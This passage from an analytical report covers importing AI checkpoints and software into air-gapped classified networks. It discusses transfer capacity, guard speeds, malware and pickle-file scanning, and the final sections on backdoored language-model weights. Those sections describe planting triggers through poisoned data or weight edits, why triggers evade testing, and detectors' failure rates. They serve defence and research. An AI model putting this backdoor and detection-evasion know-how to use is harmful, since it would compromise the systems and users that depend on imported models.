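Neither the memorandum nor the SL5 draft says how often files should cross, so the frequencies below are rough estimates.

| Item | Research outside, finished models imported | Frontier research inside an air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The main import, perhaps several a month | Few, mostly open models for comparison |
| Serving software | With new models, plus security fixes | Security fixes and new versions of public tools |
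| Python packages and public source code | A small, stable set, updated monthly or quarterly | A large, changing set, with new requests daily |
| Container images and system packages | Mostly with the serving software | Weekly or more often |
| Training data | Little, since the useful data is already inside | Tens of terabytes or more at the start, then regular additions |
| Test sets and research papers | Occasionally | Daily or weekly |
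| The company's own code | None beyond the serving software | A very large transfer when the research moves |

The two plans may import more similar amounts of data than they appear to. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), at about four bytes each, is 60 TB. That equals a year of deliveries in the five-supplier example, though video would take up far more space. The plans differ mainly in how many separate decisions they require. The first needs a few dozen large imports a year from government contractors, while the second could need thousands of small ones, many from strangers.

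The company's own code can fit in little storage and still take a lot of work to review. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo notes that leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code. A billion lines at 40 characters each is 40 GB, which fits on a memory stick. Reading them at 500 lines an hour would take 1,000 people about a year. A company would probably trust most of its own code and closely review only what runs in the Weight Enclaves, but its codebase also depends on outside packages that it may never have examined.

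A company that trains models inside an air gap doesn't need to import them, but it has to export the weights if anyone else is to use them, even though its enclave was built to keep those weights in. The operator of a Secret network who wanted such a model would still import a finished checkpoint, so the company could follow one plan and the operator the other.

### Losing daily access or exposing the weights

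People who favor keeping research outside the boundary say that an air gap would cut researchers off from the open-source work they rely on. Today a researcher can try a new library within hours of reading about it. On an SL5 network, the library would first have to go through staging and screening, and any experiment that used the protected weights would also need testing and signing. These steps would be especially hard on interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally. They need direct access to the weights and often decide what to examine next based on their latest result.

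An anonymous US official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude on a home computer what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns the department's unclassified platform, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. But it suggests that a capable model loses much of its value without the software people normally use around it.

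Supporters of SL5 can reply that the outer network allows fast experiments, and that a good internal mirror would supply the most common packages. Stored copies can also replace live access for some purposes. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's models now train with a stored version of the web. And if AI systems do most of the research, they could write many small tools instead of importing them. The objection is therefore weaker for the automated company described in the draft than for a research team that moved inside today. But even an automated researcher would benefit from knowing what others had published that week.

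The argument against doing research outside the boundary is that protection starts too late. Before a model reaches a Secret network, its weights may have spent months on a company's ordinary systems. If a foreign service copied them there, securing the later transfer can't undo the theft. If it altered them, the company might unknowingly sign the altered version, as SolarWinds did with its update. For open models such as Nemotron, theft of the weights doesn't matter because anyone can download them, but tampering still does.

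Methods are exposed to theft as well. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A competitor who stole the best methods could save years of work. Importing a finished model doesn't protect the methods behind it, which stay at the company in code, documents and people's heads.

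To reduce this exposure without moving the research, the June memorandum directs agencies to help companies secure their technology by sharing threat intelligence, testing defenses, assisting with staff vetting and protecting data centers. The help goes only to "willing" companies, so a careless company can decline it and still supply models.

An air gap wouldn't fully protect the methods either, because a researcher can explain an idea in conversation without taking out any files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the highest levels of protection could require limits on researchers' travel and communication, and that such limits would strain productivity more than securing weights does. An air gap is better suited to protecting weights, which are large and stored in a few known places.

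Nevo proposes starting with small, highly secure sites that run models but don't do their initial training. Full-scale secure data centers, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, would come later. The small sites could serve government clients and, in an emergency, protect models that turn out to be critical after training. Such a model would already have been exposed during training, but importing it would be about as simple as an import can be, because it would involve only one large checkpoint and the software to run it.

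## Whether transfer capacity is the limit

In the earlier example, five AI suppliers sent one network 60 TB of checkpoints a year. That averages about 15 megabits per second (Mbit/s), slower than many home internet connections. But checkpoints arrive in bursts, and a data diode can lose part of a file, so a better test of capacity is how long one large checkpoint takes to cross and how likely it is to arrive intact.

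### Sending data without replies

Computers send files as packets, small blocks of data that travel separately. Because a diode blocks acknowledgments, the sender can't detect which packets went missing or whether the receiver is falling behind. It therefore has to limit its rate, repeat data, or send extra packets that the receiver can use to reconstruct missing data.

Limiting the rate helps because the receiving computer holds new packets in a buffer, a small area of memory, until a program collects them. When the buffer is full, the computer discards whatever arrives next. Linux allows this kind of traffic a buffer of 213 kB by default, according to Story and den Besten. A link running at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) fills the buffer in about 1.7 milliseconds, so a program that pauses for two milliseconds to write to disk can lose data. At half the rate, the program can pause for twice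 as long before losing data.

Sending every packet twice doubles the traffic and works unless both copies of a packet are lost. Arnold lists cruder variations, such as sending to several receivers or through several diodes at once, and warns that none guarantees delivery.

The third method, forward error correction, uses less capacity. Suppose a sender has three packets of four bits each and computes a fourth from them:

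| Packet | Bits |
|---|---|
| A | 1011 |
| B | 0110 |
| C | 1100 |
| Extra | 0001 |

The sender chooses the extra packet's bits so that every column contains an even number of ones. If B goes missing, the receiver applies the same rule to the packets it has. The first column already has an even number of ones, in A and C, so B's first bit must be 0. The second column has a single one, in C, so B's second bit must be 1. The other two columns give 1 and 0, so the receiver rebuilds B as 0110.

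The extra packet adds a third to the traffic, whereas sending everything twice would double it. But the receiver can recover only one missing packet per group, so if A and B both disappear, it can't recover either. A sender can reduce this risk by alternating packets from many groups, so that a run of neighboring losses takes only one from each. Practical codes use more complex mathematics and can replace several packets per group.

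### Tests on a $70 diode

Story and den Besten measured how well these methods work on a diode they built from about $70 of parts. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. They used two converters that connect ordinary network cable to optical fiber, and a splitter that returns some of the sending converter's light to it. Without that light, the sending converter would detect no connection and would not transmit. They covered the receiving converter's transmit port with tape.

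Each combination of software and settings was tested 10,000 times by sending one gigabit (125 MB) of random data across the diode and comparing checksums at both ends. Netcat, a simple networking tool that comes with Ubuntu Linux, delivered the data intact in 93.89% of trials. It has no protection against data loss.

A minimal test program, written to find where packets were being lost, recorded every packet sent and received. On Linux, 99.99% of the losses happened because the receiving program was too slow and its buffer overflowed. Out of 400,000 trials, 18,484 failed, and all but eight of these involved an overflow. About one packet in 50 million disappeared for some other reason, possibly in the hardware or the operating system. Even with such cheap equipment, the main cause of loss was the receiving software, not the fiber.

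Several changes helped the receiver keep up:

- **A second thread:** One part of the program collected packets while another wrote them out. When a single thread did both jobs, only 33% of transfers succeeded at 500 Mbit/s.
- **Larger packets on Linux:** The program handles packets one at a time, so fewer and larger ones mean less work. With no rate limit, success rose from 10% with standard-sized packets to 99.95% with the largest ones. On Macs, the largest packets were sometimes less reliable than medium-sized ones.
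- **A larger buffer:** With 8.4 MB instead of 213 kB, no Linux setting failed more than once in 10,000 trials.

Slowing transfers down was less reliable than earlier advice on diodes had suggested. The single-threaded program succeeded 33% of the time at 500 Mbit/s but more than 99% of the time at full speed.

The larger buffer requires administrator rights on Linux. Story and den Besten mostly avoided settings that need those rights because they also wanted their results to apply to phones. A classified site controls its own machines, so it could enlarge the buffer and should do better than most of these figures.

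They also tested two established open-source programs, UDPcast and lidi, and a new one of their own, pydiode. UDPcast and lidi use forward error correction. Pydiode sends each group of 100 packets twice, then sends a hash of all the data so the receiver can tell whether the transfer worked. The table shows the fastest Linux setting at which each program completed all 10,000 trials. The last column estimates how long a 140 GB checkpoint would take at the same rate.

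| Program | Protection | Rate limit | Time per gigabit | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lidi | Error correction, 50% extra data | None | 1.61 s | 30 minutes |
| pydiode | Everything sent twice | None | 2.35 s | 44 minutes |
| Minimal test program | None | 500 Mbit/s | 2.45 s | 46 minutes |
| UDPcast | Error correction, 25% extra data | 750 Mbit/s | 3.98 s | 74 minutes |

Lidi was the fastest, but with its default of 2% extra data it failed in about one trial in 140. After a failure, its receiving program never stopped, and the experimenters had to end it with a timer. UDPcast had a similar fault once, when a receiver apparently missed the opening packet and was still waiting hours later. An unattended system would need an alarm for stuck receivers.

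A classified site might also care about how much code it has to review. Pydiode has 1,887 lines and needs only Python's standard library. Lidi has 3,592 lines, but its direct and indirect dependencies add another 887,355.

These are laboratory results from a gigabit link with no guard. The receiving computer was running no other tasks, whereas one at a real boundary might be scanning the previous file while the next arrives. Story and den Besten tested only two kinds of small computer and did not test Windows. Commercial diodes may be more or less reliable, but their makers don't publish the data.

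### From one gigabit to a whole checkpoint

Ignoring overhead, the time to send a file is its size in bytes times eight, divided by the link's speed in bits per second. At 500 Mbit/s, a 140 GB checkpoint takes about 37 minutes and a 2 TB checkpoint about 9 hours. At 10 Gbit/s, the 2 TB checkpoint takes about 27 minutes.

Reliability is harder to extend to large files, because a 2 TB checkpoint is 16,000 gigabits and every one of them has to arrive. If each gigabit succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the whole file succeeds with probability *p*¹⁶⁰⁰⁰. A success rate of 99.99% per gigabit sounds excellent, but:

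0.9999¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20

Four out of five transfers would fail. At netcat's rate, even a 10 GB container image would arrive intact less than 1% of the time.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Story and den Besten found that lost packets came in clusters, often one right after another. If losses also clustered over longer periods, such as a busy hour on the receiving computer, more transfers would arrive undamaged and the rest would have more damage. The 20% figure is therefore only a rough guide.

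Even a perfect score in 10,000 trials doesn't show that a large transfer would be reliable. If the true failure rate were 0.03%, about one such series in 20 would still show no failures, yet an unprotected 2 TB transfer would succeed less than 1% of the time. In one experiment, the minimal program completed all 10,000 trials at 750 Mbit/s, but in another with the same settings, at least one trial failed.

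Splitting the file into pieces solves most of the problem. Suppose the sender divides 2 TB into 16,000 pieces of one gigabit each, with a hash for every piece, and sends each piece twice. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of failing, both copies of a given piece fail only once in 100 million. The chance that every piece arrives is then about 99.98%. Sending the unsplit file twice would raise the chance of success only from 20% to 36%, because one of the two copies would have to arrive without any errors.

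Two passes at 500 Mbit/s take almost 18 hours. Alternatively, the high side could report which pieces are missing, and the low side could send only those, probably one or two out of the 16,000. But even a short list of piece numbers would count as an export, so someone would need permission to send it or read it out over the phone.

Long transfers can fail in other ways too. When Story and den Besten repeatedly sent streams of 1 terabit (125 GB, nearly the size of the smaller checkpoint) between two Mac minis, the machines' operating system crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours. Ordinary users might never notice a fault that rare, but it would be a nuisance on a link that has to run all year.

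### Carried drives as a fast link

Drives can move more data than most network links in the same time. If a courier takes six hours to deliver 100 TB, the average rate is about 37 Gbit/s, nearly four times the speed of a 10 Gbit/s link.

That figure covers only the journey. Someone first has to copy the files onto the drives, and DCSA's 2020 procedure required a malware scan on each side before staff copied them off again, which makes four passes over the data. If there are ten 10 TB drives that each read or write 1 GB a second, and the scanners can keep up, each pass over one drive takes 2.8 hours.

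If staff can work on all ten drives at once, the four passes take 11 hours, the whole delivery takes 17 hours, and the average rate falls to 13 Gbit/s. A site with only one scanning station has to process the drives one after another, so the delivery takes nearly five days including the journey, and the average rate is 1.9 Gbit/s.

At the same speed, the four passes take a little over two hours for a single 2 TB checkpoint. When the two networks are in the same building, carrying a drive is therefore much faster than using a 500 Mbit/s diode, though a 10 Gbit/s link is faster than either.

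### How much there is to move

In August 2026, PyPI put the total size of its release files at 43.6 TB. A post about its hosting that month gave about 100 TB for the package archives it stores (PyPI, 2026). The Python Developer Tooling Handbook suggests that the larger figure includes files in cold storage, which take up about as much space as the release files. These are left over from deleted releases and abandoned uploads, so a mirror doesn't need them.

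A few projects take up a lot of space. PyTorch's files come to 271 GB across all its releases. Automatic nightly builds of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, use about 1.8 TB under several project names. Leaving out the nightly builds would save an operator nearly as much space as a trillion-parameter checkpoint needs.

After the first copy, a mirror needs only the changes. PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files during 2025. At an average of 10 MB each, a day's files would total 107 GB, which would take less than half an hour to transfer at 500 Mbit/s. The 10 MB average is generous, because a year's files would then add almost the size of the present index.

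Few sites need all of PyPI. *From bandersnatch*, velodex's guide to switching from bandersnatch to a rival tool, estimates that most mirrors serve a set of packages thousands of times smaller than the full index. One thousandth of the index is 44 GB, which takes 12 minutes to transfer at 500 Mbit/s.

Container images for machine learning are larger than most packages and still growing. NVIDIA's *vLLM* lists roughly monthly releases of a container for running language models. The compressed image for Intel-type processors grew from 5.5 GB in December 2025 to 9.5 GB in July 2026. NVIDIA's hardened PyTorch image for government users, *PyTorch Production Branch 6*, is 10 GB and gets monthly security patches. A year of monthly updates to either image totals only about 120 GB.

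Checkpoints are still the largest single items, although their publishers often reduce the precision of the weights. Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the Chinese lab Moonshot had released a model with 2.8 trillion parameters as a 1.56 TB download, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. At 16 bits per parameter, the download would have been 5.6 TB.

### How fast guards work

Most published speeds for guards come from the companies that sell the guards. Everfox's *High Speed Guard* (2025) describes a guard on the NSA's list that can sustain more than 9 Gbit/s on a 10 Gbit/s network. That speed requires a special file-streaming protocol. The guard's ordinary drop-box, where users leave files in a folder, transfers 1.8 to 3 TB an hour, or about 4 to 7 Gbit/s.

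The drop-box used to be much slower. When Forcepoint sold the same product, its datasheet listed 25 to 50 GB an hour, so a site with an old installation may be working at a small fraction of the current speed. Everfox launched a newer version in August 2026, after it completed its latest round of testing for the NSA's list, but Intelligence Community News' *Everfox launches new high-speed guard* gives no throughput figure.

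Boeing's *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection* gives a top tested speed of 6 Gbit/s for a competing guard and 800 Mbit/s for its tactical version. Government guards are harder to assess. Arnold found no performance figures for two of them in 2016, and AFRL advertises "Extremely Large File Transfer" for X-ARBITOR without giving a rate.

The table compares several of these speeds, leaving out retransmission and overhead. The drop-box columns use the lower end of each range, and 1 PB is 1,000 TB.

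| Item | 500 Mbit/s diode | 10 Gbit/s link | Everfox drop-box | Older Forcepoint drop-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB container image | 2.7 minutes | 8 seconds | 20 seconds | 24 minutes |
| 140 GB checkpoint | 37 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 2 TB checkpoint | 8.9 hours | 27 minutes | 1.1 hours | 3.3 days |
| All of PyPI, 43.6 TB | 8.1 days | 9.7 hours | 1 day | 73 days |
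| 1 PB of training data | 185 days | 9.3 days | 23 days | 4.6 years |

The vendors' top speeds probably assume light inspection. Neither Everfox nor Boeing specifies which filters were running or what the files contained, and checking the header of a video stream takes far less work than unpacking a container image. Forcepoint's *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?*, a 2020 brief for a guard that sanitizes documents, gives a much lower figure, "1.5 Gigabits in less than six minutes", apparently for large unstructured files. That could be as slow as 4 Mbit/s, at which a 140 GB checkpoint would take three days. However, the brief's units are unreliable. It gives 9 gigabytes per second where the datasheet for the faster guard gives 9 gigabits, so the slow figure may also be wrong by a factor of eight.

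Other operators measure capacity in files. Gwin and Barrett (2016), in *Cross-domain Transfer*, described an organization that moved more than a billion files a year through three Air Force guard systems, over 250 times the number of new files on PyPI in 2025. Predoiu, in *NATO Naval Force Achieves NCSC-Certified Cross Domain File Security*, claims that a navy using products from the vendor OPSWAT moves more than a million files a day. The number of files therefore seems manageable, but a short message and a wheel full of compiled code each count as one file.

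Sharing also reduces each user's speed. In 2015 the Air Force program had 734 data flows on 73 systems, about ten per system. If ten flows shared a 9 Gbit/s guard equally, each would get 900 Mbit/s, and a 2 TB checkpoint would take about five hours instead of 30 minutes. This is a disadvantage of the shared services that AFRL recommends as the first choice.

Faster equipment may come. In December 2024 the Missile Defense Agency's *High-efficiency, High-Performance Cross Domain Solution (CDS) for Unattended Applications* invited small companies to design a cross-domain solution that could reach 100 Gbit/s on less than 12 watts. At that speed, 2 TB would cross in under three minutes. But this is a research target, and no vendor advertises a product that comes close to it.

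### When inspection takes longer than the transfer

Every file has to pass through both the link and the inspection, so the slower of the two limits how much can cross. A malware scanner that reads 100 MB a second needs 5.6 hours to scan a 2 TB checkpoint. It can keep up with a 500 Mbit/s diode, but on a 10 Gbit/s link, scanning takes more than 12 times as long as the transfer. If a second scanner of the same speed starts only when the first has finished, the scanning time doubles.

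A site can shorten some of the wait by buying more scanning machines. Publishers usually split large checkpoints into many files, so the site can scan them on several machines at once. Some delay will remain because a guard can confirm a file's hash only after the last byte has arrived, so it has to hold the whole file before releasing any of it.

For finished models and packages, the link is therefore the constraint mainly where it is old, slow or heavily shared. Every new checkpoint would cause a noticeable delay at a site with a tactical guard or the older drop-box. A site whose software has to restart a 2 TB transfer from the beginning after each error would have the same problem, but better software would fix it without new hardware.

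Moving research inside the boundary could make capacity a serious problem even with good equipment. The 60 TB of text in the earlier example would cross a 10 Gbit/s link in about 13 hours, but a petabyte of video would occupy the link for more than nine days. Carrying the data in on drives suits shipments like that better, provided the site has enough scanning stations.

Software for experiments, by contrast, transfers quickly. A 10 GB container image crosses a 10 Gbit/s link in eight seconds, and most Python wheels take less than one second. Nearly all the delay in importing these files comes from inspection and human approval.

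## Whether inspection can tell safe code and model files from unsafe ones

Inspection causes much of the delay in importing software, and that delay is worthwhile only if inspection can tell dangerous files from harmless ones. With documents, a guard can largely avoid the need to make this distinction by rebuilding each file, because it is possible to list in advance everything a harmless document may contain.

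Nobody can write such a list for programs. A backup tool reads every file on a disk and copies it to another computer, and so does a program that steals data. The two programs could contain identical instructions and differ only in who chose the destination.

A perfect checker is also mathematically impossible. Suppose a checker could correctly determine, for any program, whether it would ever delete the user's files. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, deletes the files if the answer is no, and leaves them alone if the answer is yes. The checker would be wrong either way. Any real checker must therefore pass some harmful programs, reject some harmless ones, or sometimes give no answer. Its usefulness in practice depends on how often it does each.

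### What each kind of scan detects

A signature scanner, the kind that looks for known malware, is fast and rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses anything new. (These signatures have nothing to do with the digital signatures that publishers put on files.)

Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool might check whether data from a password file can reach a network connection, which could expose a new attack built from familiar steps. Static analysis works less well when a program assembles some of its instructions only while running, and it can't establish whether the user wanted the connection.

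A sandbox records what a program does when it runs, regardless of how its code is written. But the record covers only that run on that machine, so code that stays inactive during the test will look harmless.

All three methods can miss a deliberate flaw. If a maintainer leaves out one length check in a library that reads images, an attacker could later take control of a computer with a specially made image. The missing check looks like an ordinary mistake, and the library behaves normally during a test.

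### Missed packages and false alarms

PyPI began a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and ended it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025). Montaruli and colleagues built a detector that learns from examples of malicious and harmless Python packages and lets operators choose how many false alarms to tolerate.

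In one trial, the detector was set to flag about one harmless package in 1,000, a rate that would suit a public repository. Over 37 days it examined 91,949 packages from PyPI and averaged 2.48 malicious packages found and 2.18 false alarms a day. In another trial, it monitored the 1,596 packages that a multinational software company used, and produced 1.24 false alarms a day at a much more sensitive setting that allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%. A classified site resembles the company more than it resembles PyPI, so it could probably use the sensitive setting too.

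These trials don't show how many malicious packages the detector missed, because nobody checked all the unflagged packages by hand. Attackers can also disguise their code. When Montaruli and colleagues rewrote malicious packages without changing what they did, the new versions got past several existing detectors 87% of the time. Training their own detector on disguised packages made it 2.5 times as robust. In a test on 122,398 packages, the retrained detector found six more disguised packages than the original but two fewer undisguised ones.

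Language models can inspect code more flexibly than a fixed set of rules can. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages, using five prompts and up to three randomness settings. The models missed more than half of the malicious files in only 1.6% of these combinations, but in 51%, most of the files they flagged were harmless.

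The best model, GPT-4.1, made almost no mistakes. Most of the other models' results depended heavily on how the request was worded, and got much worse when worked examples were added. The test was also easier than a real import review. None of the harmless packages had more than 260 lines of code, while a machine-learning library can have millions. Longer packages were harder for the models to analyze. When asked to identify the specific behaviors that made a package malicious, the models missed 59% of them. Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to choose packages for human review. Newer models would probably do better but still need testing on packages of realistic size.

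Wheels often contain compiled code, which is harder to read. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports a test in which AI agents searched compiled programs of about 40 MB, such as web servers, for backdoors that the experimenters had added. A backdoor is a hidden feature that gives an attacker access or control. The agents had no source code but could use professional analysis tools such as Ghidra. To pass, an agent had to identify the backdoor and say where it was.

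| AI model | Backdoors found | Clean programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 46% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 also found 49%. Quesma's *Introducing BinaryAudit* says the benchmark's designers, who worked with a reverse-engineering specialist, hadn't expected AI agents to have such skills at all. The published results only cover models up to early 2026, and labs have released stronger ones since, so an agent could probably find well over 49% now. Even so, a site would need a much higher rate before treating a clean result as evidence that a compiled library was safe.

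Most malicious packages on PyPI target anyone who installs them, and the measured detection rates apply mainly to such attacks. A foreign intelligence service could write code solely to get into one classified network, so the rates may not hold for that code.

### Why loading a model file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, which Python carries out in order. An instruction might add a number to a list, fetch a named function from a Python library, or call that function with certain inputs. PyTorch's older checkpoint format uses pickle because a saved model can include complicated objects as well as numbers.

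Whoever creates a pickle file chooses which Python functions it calls. These can include functions that delete files or run operating-system commands, as well as those that rebuild a table of weights. Malicious code can therefore run as soon as a researcher loads the model.

Safetensors, a newer format, has no instructions for calling functions. The file begins with the length of its header. The header lists each block of weights by name, with its dimensions, its type of number and its position in the file. The rest is the numbers themselves. A block might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, with two bytes per number:

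4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes

A guard can confirm that the header of a safetensors file assigns each block of data exactly the number of bytes that its shape and number type require, and that the blocks fill the rest of the file with no gaps. A program that reads safetensors can still have bugs, but the format is so simple that there are few places where one could occur.

Pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,023 model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. All dated from between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. The most popular pickle file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

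A site that refuses pickle files can still use models distributed in that format. Staff can load the file on an isolated low-side machine, extract the numbers and save them as safetensors. Like rebuilding a PDF, this keeps the content the researcher needs and discards the instructions. Malicious code could still run on the isolated machine and alter the numbers before staff save them. Staff should wipe the machine after each conversion so that the code can't affect the next one.

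They can lower that risk with a restricted loader, which permits only functions from an approved list. But some harmless models need functions that aren't on the list. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which one such loader, PickleBall, refused 51 of 252 harmless models. It refused 36 of the test's 51 models from YOLO, a popular family for detecting objects in images.

Safetensors also protects only the weights file. Some model repositories include Python files that define the model's structure, which need the same checks as any other package. Some other alternatives to pickle are less safe than safetensors. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested Hugging Face's built-in scanners on attacks in other formats, and one scanner flagged files that another skipped as a type it didn't handle.

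### Tests of model-file scanners

Sites that do accept pickle can scan the files before loading them. Qin and colleagues compared their own scanner, DITTO, with three others on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates below leave out files that a scanner couldn't process.

| Scanner | Files it could process | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
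| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

Fickling caught nearly every malicious file, but only because it flagged nearly every file. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, also flags harmless files, but less often. Of the thousands of recent pickle files that already had a Hugging Face scan result, 21 were labeled "unsafe". The experimenters examined those 21 by hand and found them all harmless.

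DITTO does better because it considers how a file uses a function as well as which function it calls. It traces the instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then gives the relevant steps to a language model to judge. Its accuracy depends on that model, and with a small one, GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that ran a command without doing damage. Its designers also built the test collection, which includes a type of attack they had discovered, so DITTO might do worse on other collections.

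*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a system that loads a model in a sandbox, gives it an artificial input, and records its requests to the operating system. It raises an alarm only if the requests match a harmful pattern, such as reading a password file and then sending data to another computer.

They ran it on 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in the spring of 2026. It found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600. One would have given an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. That model had been online for three days and had been downloaded 108 times. Four scanners that don't run the model caught between 29% and 93% of the 41.

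That comparison favors ModelShield, because it leaves out any malicious model that ModelShield missed. Ali and Case also ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models and reviewed every alarm by hand. Eight of the 565 flagged models were malicious, and ModelShield had found five of them. A site that used all the scanners would catch more, but its staff would have to review about 70 harmless models for every malicious one.

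ModelShield also missed some malicious files that did nothing harmful in the sandbox. On an older collection of 336 files, it raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 labeled malicious. In 23 of those 37, the added code ran but did something harmless, such as printing a message. Those misses matter less, although a real attacker could replace the message with something worse. Five other files needed packages that the sandbox didn't have, and ModelShield detected all five once the experimenters installed the packages. Another four could work only on Windows. A low-side sandbox that differs from the high-side machines could miss attacks in the same way.

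The sandbox has to use the model as well as load it, because 19 of the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face acted maliciously only during use. The whole test took a median of 12 seconds per model, so time is not an obstacle for small files.

Ali and Case reported that Fickling detected only 2 of 84 malicious files, but Qin and colleagues found that it missed hardly any in a collection that included nearly all of those files. Software versions, settings and the treatment of unreadable files could each explain some of the difference. A site should therefore test a scanner on its own machines before relying on published detection rates.

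### How correct-looking weights can hide a backdoor

A checkpoint can pass all these tests and still contain a model that someone has trained to misbehave. Training adjusts a model's weights until its answers resemble those in the training examples. An attacker can add examples that pair questions containing a secret phrase, the trigger, with harmful answers. The model then learns to respond harmfully when the trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise.

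In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) planted a backdoor of this kind in Gemma 3 270M, a small model that writes code. When a request contained the trigger, the model wrote code that sent its data to a different internet address from the one the user had named. The checkpoint differed from a clean one only in the values of its weights. A safetensors file of those weights would contain no code for a scanner to find, and a supplier could sign it without knowing about the backdoor.

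Attackers can sometimes plant a backdoor in a model without poisoning its training data. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted backdoors by changing a small share of the weights after training. The study covered 18 checkpoints, the largest with 31.3 billion parameters.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the trigger. If the trigger is three words in a particular order from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and testing them all at a million per second would take about four years. Triggers can also be longer, or depend on a subject or tone.

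An outside attacker can't type a trigger into a classified network, but could put one in a foreign document that intelligence analysts read. The attacker could also choose a trigger that is rare elsewhere but common on the network, such as the name of a weapon.

### Attempts to find hidden triggers

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced a program on this problem in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights. It is fast but works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It was arguably more successful in the program's competitions but needs much more computation.

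In one competition on language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. The evaluators then tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and results varied widely, with the worst close to random guessing. A less reliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker if people use the model often. But in an earlier competition on question-answering models, weaker triggers made little difference to detection, so the problem doesn't affect every kind of model equally.

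Language models were the hardest case. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest models. They also say nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that none of it remains.

Later experiments have had some success with narrower tasks. Bulut studied supplier updates to a model that a team already trusts. A script compares the old and new weights and lists the words that the update affects most. A language model then checks this list alongside a description of the intended change and flags anything that looks suspicious.

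| Test | Updates flagged |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor | 40 of 47 |
| Clean updates | 7 of 320 |
| Backdoor that adds an extra request | 6 of 15 |
| Backdoor that changes one character of the address | 0 of 12 |
| Main backdoor in an adapter, a small add-on to the weights | 0 of 48 |

A different check did better on the main backdoor. It ran the old and new models on six sample tasks and listed the words that had become more likely. Given that list, the language model flagged 46 of the 47 full updates and 41 of the 48 adapters. A backdoor can therefore slightly change the probabilities behind a model's answers even when the answers look normal, so staff who test a model should record those probabilities as well as the text. The weights-based check's false-alarm rate of about 2% would be acceptable for a site that imports a few dozen models a year.

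But both checks compare a model with an earlier version that the team already trusts, so a site can't use them on a completely new model. Bulut's test also used a small model and an attacker who wasn't trying to evade detection, though a brief test on a billion-parameter model gave similar results.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, went further and recovered part of the trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, a formula applied to the weights ranked one of the trigger's words, or a piece of one, first in the whole vocabulary. The backdoors were in two small models, the larger with about 360 million parameters. In eight other models, apparently trained to defeat the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall but still did in some parts of the weights.

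Microsoft's scanner, announced in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), relies on models memorizing some of their poisoned examples. It prompts a model to reproduce those examples and looks for recurring phrases. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a significant advance, and notes that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of one set of six models that wrote insecure code. The scanner is designed mainly to find triggers that are fixed phrases.

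A trigger that depends on tone could be much harder to recover this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that misbehaved when a user sounded obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The experimenters let the model write freely 512 times, and only one result related to the backdoor. It mentioned Harry Potter, but without the obsessive tone needed to trigger the misbehavior.

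False alarms are a problem here too. While developing a scanner, Tanveer tested it on 22 models. It correctly labeled four of the five backdoored models, but labeled the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious". The scanner could help an investigator decide which model to study first, but a site that admitted only models with a clean result would have admitted none of the 22.

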